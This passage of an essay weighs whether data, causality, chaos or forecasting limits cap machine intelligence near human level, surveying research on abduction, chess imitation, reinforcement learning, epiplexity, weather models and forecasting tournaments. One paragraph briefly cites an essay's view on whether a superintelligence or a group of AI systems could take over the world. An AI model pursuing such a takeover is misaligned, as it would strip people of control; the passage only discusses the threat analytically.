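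Zahavy argues that Einstein made the jump by imagining the physical sensation of falling, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of doing the same because they only manipulate words. Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated world to act in, where it could, for example, cut the cable of Einstein's lift and see what happens.

He concedes, however, that a current language model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that it might also notice the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of light. The second concession weakens the claim that there was no error to learn from. Newtonian gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. A learner that looked for contradictions between theories, as well as errors in predictions, would have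 had a reason to revise Newton's theory.

Other critics reject the claim that abduction needs a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. No bodily sensation suggested this to him. They also cite an argument by Zheng-Xin that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory.

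Their claim that Planck had no data set to compress is too simple. He first found a formula that fitted new measurements of radiation, then looked for a theory that would justify it. Induction therefore played a part, but the example still shows that a physicist can make a radical proposal by working with equations.

Balani and Panda's own theory is that what is missing is a physical penalty for errors, borne by the system that makes them. They point to results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder tasks while the spread of its answers hardly changed. This suggests that the model is poor at detecting its own errors, which is a real weakness in a scientist. The results do not show that every language model must have this weakness, or that a physical penalty would fix it.

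*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a possible counterexample, in which a model was given a diagram from gravitational-wave research, proposed that the diagram's mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map matter in space, and then checked the proposal. Farmer adds that one case can refute a claim that something is impossible, but cannot show that models do it reliably.

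*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) finds, in a more controlled test, that several models can abandon their usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out. But the researchers supplied those constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumptions to give up.

AI discoveries also provide evidence. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula in particle physics and another OpenAI model proved it. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan calls this disproof real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. Neither result replaced the foundations of a science, but both make it harder to argue that language models only repeat what they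 have read.

Chollet's ARC puzzles are another difficulty for Zahavy's argument. Zahavy accepts that they require an abductive leap, because a solver sees too few examples to find the rule by statistics, but AI systems now solve most of them. This leaves only the claim about physical sensation, which Planck's example undermines.

Zahavy's history also shows that the date in Hassabis's test is too late. Einstein thought of the equivalence principle in 1907 while writing a review of relativity, and included it in the published article. By the end of 1911, he had also published a prediction that gravity bends light. A model with all the knowledge of 1911 could therefore read about the jump that Zahavy considers impossible for it. It would still have to realise that gravity could be curvature and then find the equations, and Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly find the equations. A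 test of whether a machine can make the jump itself would need training data that stops at the end of 1906.

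## Whether the available data caps what a machine can learn

A model whose training data stop in 1906 can draw only on what people had written down by then. *Limits to Learning*, a LessWrong essay, argues that every mind is always in a similar position, because people and machines owe nearly all their ability to what they have absorbed from others, and useful new knowledge comes slowly, through trial and error.

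### The argument from culture

The essay builds on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Animals learn during their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them. Humans copy each other, so each generation can start from what the previous one worked out. Even a seemingly easy skill like counting to a hundred depends on this inheritance. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before adopting better ones from elsewhere, and the author doubts that a modern reader would have invented the better system in ancient Rome. On this view, humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. The difference is that human children are born with a strong urge to imitate, into a culture that gives them something worth imitating.

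The author finds the same pattern in scaling laws, using a model's size to represent how much it thinks and its training data to represent how much it has observed. Extra thinking brings diminishing returns when observations are scarce. In the scaling formula, limited data adds to the loss even if the model is infinitely large.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience of Go within days, so it looks like a counterexample. The author replies that Go is a simulation, so the program could get virtually unlimited data by playing against itself, whereas learning about reality requires observing it. The author argues that a lone superintelligence could not take over the world at its first attempt, because it would have had nothing to practise on, but considers a large group of AI systems with their own culture a serious danger.

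One commenter objected that some people copy and reuse ideas far better than others, that intelligence includes how fast someone learns, and that not just any educated contemporary of Einstein could have discovered general relativity. The author answered that somebody else would probably have made very similar discoveries within a few years, and that even the mathematician John von Neumann's achievements were fairly incremental. Another commenter asked whether there was a limit to how well a chimpanzee could read and write. The author replied that there must be, but that a chimpanzee has about a third as many synapses as a human, which is still far more than ChatGPT has parameters, and that only a way to train its brain is missing.

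Arguments based on counting synapses are weak. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught a chimpanzee called Nim about 125 signs, but Nim never learned to form sentences as children do. Terrace concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers' latest signs, so Nim's main problem was not a lack of imitation. A child learns more than a chimpanzee from similar lessons because the two learn differently. The scaling formula describes transformers, so it does not set a limit for every kind of mind.

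The history of culture is also evidence against a ceiling near today's human level. By the author's own account, human brains 10,000 years ago were capable of much greater intelligence than people showed at the time, and human brains probably still have unused capacity.

The remaining, narrower claim is that a machine cannot go beyond its data. Whether this is true depends on whether the data are human writing, passive observations or data the machine generates itself.

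### Can a model exceed the people it learns from?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that this need not make them level off at human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply two primes, but a model that sees 8,633 must factorise it to predict what comes next. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication instantly, but no known method makes the prediction practical. Similarly, scientists know how their experiment turned out when they write it up, but a model has to predict the result. Training would therefore keep rewarding improvement well beyond the human level.

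Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that near-perfect prediction would take a wildly superhuman system, but pointed out that real models are far from perfect. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing remarkable. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, added that a system with limited resources would not use them on predictions that require too much of them.

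*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that support both sides. In one, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that each symbol would follow another. A model was given only part of the table, followed by the sequence. It learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program never did because it looked them up in the table. In another experiment, a program scrambled a row of black and white cells, and the researchers hid some of the starting cells from the model. The model learned to account for every possible combination of hidden cells, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with their number. Prediction can therefore teach a model skills that the source of its data never used, if the model has enough computing power to learn them.

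titotal, who wrote the rebuttal of the webcam passage, objected to Yudkowsky's argument with an example from chess. A model trained only on human games would get better and better at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves, but Stockfish, a leading chess program, would still crush it. Tom Shlomi replied that some texts name the winner before listing the moves, so a good enough predictor might play superhumanly when told that its side wins. titotal thought that it would still be matching patterns in human games.

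#### Learning chess from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can outplay the people it learned from. They trained small transformers to predict the text of online chess games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board, and limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. A 500-point rating lead corresponds to a score of about 95%, counting a draw as half a win, so the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 was far better than any of them. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

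The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At the normal setting, a model picks each move with the probability it assigns to people playing it. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always picks the move with the highest probability.

Suppose every position in a game has five legal moves, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in openings but guesses in endgames, and another does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings and half are endgames, each player is right 60% of the time. A model trained on both players' moves gives the best move a probability of 60%, the average of 100% and 20%, and gives each of the others 10%. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it is right 60% of the time, like each player. If it always picks the most probable move, it is right every time.

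This works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that different players make in different places. It cannot remove mistakes that most players share. Models trained on ImageNet likewise learned the consistent errors in its labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the higher-rated games contained less varied moves, which may explain why the third model did not improve on its data.

They caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A rating of 1,500 is also far below Carlsen's. But the experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never outperform its teachers. A model trained on most human writing can combine the knowledge of virologists, lawyers and programmers, though surpassing each of them in their own field takes more than cancelling out individual errors by majority vote.

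A reviewer of the LessWrong version of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers had stopped training their models only to predict human text.

### Watching and acting

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, raised an objection that would apply to any amount of passively collected data. In 2018, he described the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting". A learner that only observes can learn which things occur together, but choosing what to do requires knowing what an action would change.

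Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom chose to take a drug. Of those who took it, 80% recovered, compared with 40% of the others. The drug may have raised every patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 80%. Or it may have done nothing, and half the patients had a mild form of the disease, from which everyone recovers, while the other half had a severe form, from which only 20% recover. If 75 of the 100 patients who took the drug had the mild form, and only 25 of the others did, the records would look the same.

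| Recovery rate | If the drug works | If the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who chose the drug | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who did not | 40% | 40% |
| All patients, if doctors gave everyone the drug | 80% | 60% |
| All patients, if nobody took the drug | 40% | 60% |

A trial that assigned the drug by coin toss would soon show which of the two explanations is right, but a million more records of the same kind would not help.

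The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved, generalises this example. For almost all causal systems, no amount of observation is enough to determine the effects of every action. This strictly limits any learner, human or machine, that only observes and makes no assumptions about causes. Extra knowledge can lift the limit. For example, if the records showed how severe each case was, and nothing else affected both the choice of treatment and recovery, anyone could work out the treatment's effect by comparing cases of the same severity.

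An AI system can also run experiments, for example by changing one line of a program and running it again. Even text contains more than passive observation in Pearl's sense, because people write about their experiments. A report of the coin-toss trial gives a model the evidence that was missing from the hospital records.

A model can learn from passive data how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert who tested which variables affected which and then used the answer to reach a goal. Once the agents could act, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models trained to predict text could also apply such strategies after seeing a few examples with explanations.

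If nobody has run an experiment and existing knowledge doesn't imply its result, a machine can't learn the result by reading. Somebody has to run the experiment, and *Limits to Learning* is right that this takes time, however intelligent the experimenter is.

### What a closed system can add

Some machines keep improving without any new observations. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself, yet information theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If a computer applies a procedure f to x, then

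K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method are both short. Anyone who ran them again with the same random seed could reproduce the trained network, so its megabytes of weights contain hardly any more information, in this sense, than the original program.

But this measure ignores the cost of computation. The rules of chess determine perfect play, but nobody can work it out from them in practice. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called epiplexity for learners with limited computing time. Imagine sending someone a data set in two parts, a program that predicts the data and the corrections needed to recover them exactly. Among all the programs that run within the time limit, choose the one that minimises

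length of the program + average length of the corrections

Epiplexity is the length of the program a learner uses to predict the data, and it measures how much structure the learner can find. The corrections to the program's predictions are what still looks random to the learner. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program can shorten the corrections. A million alternating 0s and 1s also have almost none, because a tiny program predicts them perfectly. English text has a lot, because predicting it well takes a long program.

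Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 black or white cells to show that computation can create such structure. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take the starting row and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Resulting pattern | Structure to learn | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
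| Rule 15 | Repeats regularly | Little | Little |
| Rule 30 | Looks random | Almost none | A great deal |
| Rule 54 | Complex but partly predictable | A lot | Some |

Eight bits are enough to specify any of these rules, so they hardly differ in algorithmic information. Yet only rule 54 gives a learner much to discover, such as shapes that move across the row and collide in regular ways. A computer with enough time could ignore the shapes and apply the rule 48 times. The shapes help a learner without enough time to do that, just as strategy helps chess players who cannot calculate every line to the end.

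A closed system can therefore produce valuable training data, but a large quantity is not enough. For example, the cellular automaton Rule 30 could generate any amount of data without a model learning anything from it.

How much a learner gets from data also depends on how the data are presented. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and one with the final position first. Models that saw the final position first had to work backwards and learned more structure. They later judged positions more accurately than the other models but were no better at chess puzzles.

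Even so, a fixed data set has a limit. Finzi and colleagues derive from the usual scaling formula that, with unlimited computing power, the structure a model can extract grows in proportion to D^(1−β). With the 2022 value of β, ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure. This supports the essay's claim, but only for a fixed body of text and one kind of learner. It doesn't show how useful the structure is, since epiplexity measures only its amount.

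How efficiently a system can learn is a separate question from how much structure is available to learn. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) derives a minimum for a mathematical measure of inefficiency when learning has to happen in a limited time. The result does not limit what the system can eventually become.

### Learning from a verifier

In chess, the rules determine who has won. For other tasks, a closed system needs a verifier, an automatic check of whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Developers can then train a model on its own attempts using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

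In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training signal for it is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get a signal of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so the model shifts towards the successful approach. If all eight fail, every signal is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include a success.

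#### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They compared models before and after this training on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

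An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the first problem in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving the second problem in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average share solved in one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average share solved within 256 attempts | Almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model's abilities limit what current methods of this kind can achieve. They checked some of the original models' reasoning by hand to make sure the models weren't just guessing. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve. They suggest that longer training, better exploration or more interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

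But greater reliability can make new tasks possible. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the task 36% of the time. If the original model were tested 256 times, it would almost certainly fail every time, so the test would not show what training could achieve.

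Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found evidence for both views. They taught versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems of two to five steps by working forwards, backwards or either way. Each method suited half the problems. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while models that knew both learned which one to use and scored at least 95%. No new methods emerged, but the models learned to apply familiar ones to longer problems than any in their earlier training.

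Cai and colleagues tried to raise the limit with outside help. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. This raised the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points compared with the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The result suggests that a few dozen good examples can make a lot of further practice productive, but it does not show that a closed system can expand its abilities alone, because the teacher supplied outside information.

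#### Proofs that nobody had written

The mathematical results of 2026 show more strongly than experiments on small models that a machine can go beyond everything its human sources knew, even in a field where it gets no new data from outside. AI contributed to results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely linked to the prime numbers. The systems drew on centuries of human mathematics, but nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to imitate, and the proof required no new observations of the physical world.

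For such discoveries, it matters less whether training creates new abilities or makes rare successes more common. If a proof checker can reliably verify a correct proof, one success in a million attempts is enough to find one.

### Where answers are hard to check

A human or an AI model can judge answers where no proof checker exists, but an imperfect judge is much less useful on hard problems. Suppose a set of problems is so hard that only 1% of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Only about 8% of the approved answers will be right, so a model trained on them would learn mostly from mistakes. If half the original answers were right, 90% of the approved answers would be right.

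*SARL* (2026) describes dependence on automatic verifiers as a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous, and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead. This may improve the model's reasoning, but a well-structured argument can still start from a false belief about the world.

*Limits to Learning* asks whether readers would rather have every research paper from the next fifty years or an IQ of 200, or even 400. In pure mathematics, a sufficiently intelligent reader could in principle derive the papers' results. In medicine, the papers would be much harder to replace, because they would include the results of trials that nobody could work out in advance.

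Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, reports a dispute about how much a shortage of data matters for AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to learn mostly from digital tasks, which it can practice easily. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, it might need only a little data from each new field. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to get around the shortage.

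Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Some of it is know-how that experts have never written down, and some would have to come from studies that nobody has done. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for AI models, including some that train them to resist hidden malicious instructions. Designing that training takes people skilled at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says only a limited number are available to hire.

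The disagreement is partly about whether skill at learning in digital environments would carry over to physical ones. GPT-6 Astra quickly learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles, but those puzzles gave immediate feedback, which factories and companies often don't. Davidson's argument is therefore plausible for learning to use new software, but much less certain for learning to run a company over decades.

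Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He suspects that AI developers would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that many such setbacks could delay more capable AI by several years. Even on this pessimistic view, machines could eventually acquire the missing knowledge.

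## Unpredictable systems and the limits of forecasting

With enough time and money, a company could record the know-how of a chip factory, but nobody can record next year's weather in advance. If much of what matters is similarly unpredictable, the world itself limits what intelligence can achieve. That limit would apply to both people and machines, but it supports premise 3 of the skeptics' argument only if people are already close to it.

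### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error in the forecast. Suppose a buoy drifts in currents that double any error in its predicted position every day, and a search crew needs to know its position to within about a kilometre. A measurement accurate to a metre gives a useful forecast for ten days, since ten doublings turn 1 metre into 1,024. A measurement accurate to a millimetre gives twenty days, and one accurate to a micrometre gives thirty.

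In general, if e is the initial error, E the largest tolerable error and T the doubling time, a forecast remains useful for

T × log₂(E/e)

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1,000), or about 10, doubling periods, however precise the first measurement was.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that this unpredictability puts a low ceiling on some abilities, even for an unlimited intellect. They accept that averages often remain predictable. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2030 can still say how often it rains there in July. But they add that in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably.

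### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates a ceiling on prediction for an idealised pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others.

1. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. It then hits the disc at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a direction that differs by at least d/2 radians, with d in centimetres.
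2. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least d radians.
3. Over the 5 centimetres to the next disc, the error grows to at least 5d.

The error grows fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it is about 244 million times larger. An initial error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to make the ball miss a disc it should have hit in the centre. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

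But that ceiling is well above the human level. If someone judges the ball's position to the nearest millimetre, their forecast reaches the same error after two bounces. A machine with perfect instruments could predict six times as far ahead, although this advantage would come more from its instruments than from its intelligence.

### Control needs less foresight than prediction

You can plan a strategy that works consistently even when you can't predict what will happen, contrary to what Heninger argues in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. The essay itself describes how professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reviewer quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, until tiredness stops them.

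Frequent correction can control even the chaotic part. Suppose a machine nudges the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its course after every bounce. By the next bounce the error has grown to half a millimetre, and the machine reduces it to a tenth of a millimetre again. It could do this for a thousand bounces without predicting more than one bounce ahead. If it could act only after every fourth bounce, the error would grow to about 6 centimetres and it would lose control of the ball.

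One commenter in that discussion gives two real examples. Experimental fusion reactors confine a chaotic plasma with controllers that are very fast but not very sophisticated. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright without any prediction if its base vibrates quickly enough.

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, make a similar point about planning in economics. In their model, short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones if people can adjust their decisions as they go. The American Economic Association gives farmers as an example of people who can't, because they cannot change their crops a couple of months into the season.

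Controlling a chaotic system also requires staying in contact with it and having some way to influence it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter points out that a chaotic system drifts off course again once contact is lost, and that opponents with faster feedback could cancel out an intervention. Chaos therefore matters most for one-off decisions and for systems nobody can steer.

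Chaos doesn't put the ceiling on intelligence near the human level. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* observes that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who still manage to plan. To establish that machines could do little better, a skeptic would have to show that people have already found almost all the regularities there are. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. Such an AI would be far more capable than humanity, though not omniscient.

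### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

In 1969, Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firmer limit than the one in the buoy example. Small weather patterns change faster than large ones, so errors in measuring them grow faster. Suppose measuring the large patterns gives a week of useful forecasts, and each halving of the smallest pattern measured adds half as much time as the step before. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds 14, however fine the measurements. This finite limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.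 Later simulations gave a limit of between 15 and a little over 20 days.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. Their method works backwards from weather that has already happened:

1. Start GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere at some time in 2020.
2. Compare its forecast with the weather that followed.
3. Calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and change the values to reduce it.
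4. Repeat this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

They did this for 732 starting times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the procedure to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than unadjusted ones until day 33. The changes to the starting values were about as large as typical errors in the recorded state, so the adjusted values were plausible.

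Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting values required knowing the later weather. The same starting values also reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, by only 21% at four days, when the benefit was greatest. The reduction for GraphCast at four days was 62%, so some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

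A follow-up study makes the 30-day result look weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself separately for each forecast and left the starting values unchanged. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting values. Because the two methods work about equally well, the improvement can't show whether the starting values or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say that overfitting makes them less certain that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

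Models like GraphCast may also be less sensitive to small disturbances than the real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI weather models lack this sensitivity, known as the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out small, fast patterns. The paper compares published versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps was useful for only 2 days because its errors grew rapidly, more like the butterfly effect.

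Vonich and Hakim suggested a different interpretation in their first paper, that small errors may have little effect on large weather patterns. The evidence doesn't yet show which interpretation is right. The traditional limit may be too low, but nobody has shown how to use this method to forecast past it in real time.

A different supposed limit on weather forecasting clearly does not hold. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of observations. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. Like the limit on the single-layer perceptron, the estimate applied to only one method, which searches the records for a day like today and copies what happened next. Neural networks instead learn how weather patterns change from one moment to the next, and can apply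 what they learn in one region to another.

Predicting less detail can also extend the forecasting horizon. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model trained to predict only the slowly changing features of the weather and ignore the fine detail. When forecasting five to six weeks ahead, the model beat a leading physics-based system on several measures.

### How predictable are people's lives?

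Researchers have no equations of motion for a human life, so they have to estimate how predictable it is from how well their predictions turn out. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of American children at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. They had nearly 13,000 variables on each of about 4,200 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Teams saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

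*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported results as R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11% compared with guessing the average. A simple four-variable baseline did almost as well as the best entries.

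The teams used a variety of methods, yet their predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests they had all reached the same limit. That limit applies to predictors with these particular inputs, and part of it may come from having only about 2,100 families to learn from. In 2024, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that some of the error was irreducible, because the survey had missed important facts or important events had not happened yet. Records of millions of families might support better predictions, but records made when a child is nine still could not include later events, such as an accident at twelve.

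The challenge provides little evidence for or against premise 3, because it did not compare the teams with people who knew the families or with expert human forecasters.

### Professional forecasters against AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. This applies premise 3 to a single task, and it is unusually easy to test because forecasting tournaments compare AI with people.

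The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots gave it 50%, the bots score −18. The table shows their average score per question, from *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

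| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was like assigning a 61% probability to the right answer when the bots assigned 50%. In summer 2026, it was like assigning 50.1% to the bots' 50%.

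Bots have done even better in open competition. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. In Wilson's ranking of individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

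*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, "soon to be" is easier to defend, because the bots only tied with the professionals, which is not meaningful outperformance, and the Metaculus questions also covered subjects such as car deliveries and petrol prices. Still, the bots had been far behind the professionals about a year earlier.

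An AI forecaster can be more useful than an equally accurate human because it works faster. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Where frequent correction can replace foresight, a forecaster that can update thousands of forecasts every hour has an advantage over a slower one with the same accuracy.

### Has AI reached a ceiling or is it still rising?

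AI should catch up with human forecasters and then level off if they are already close to the irreducible error, but pull ahead if they are far from it. Both explanations predict a period of near-equality, so the results for 2026 fit either.

The head-to-head score does not measure how close forecasters are to the lowest achievable loss. It measures the difference between two forecasters' losses, so if they have the same information, the irreducible part of the loss cancels out. A tie means only that both are equally far above this floor. Suppose the professionals' average loss is 45 points per question. If the floor is 44, an AI with the same information can lead them by at most 1 point. If the floor is 25, an AI could eventually lead them by 20, the professionals' own margin over the bots in 2025.

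Some evidence points towards a ceiling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a likely tie between AI models and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on the same test did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Market prices may be close to the best possible forecasts, or they may just be hard to beat by a margin large enough to detect.

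Other evidence suggests that forecasting can still improve. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters have fixable problems, such as failing to read some web pages. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the ceiling. The study also suggests that world events are less chaotic than pinball. If errors doubled every 20 days, forecasting 240 days further ahead would require information about 4,000 times more precise, which superforecasters surely don't have.

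The two Metaculus teams also disagreed. The spring results imply that their scores on individual questions typically differed by around 18 points, about the difference between forecasting 50% and 60%. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probabilities, so at least one team fell short of the best possible forecast, or each knew something the other didn't. In either case, somebody could have made a better forecast from what the two teams knew together, though it is unclear how much better. Averaging forecasts of 50% and 60% guarantees an expected gain of only about half a point over the teams' average score.

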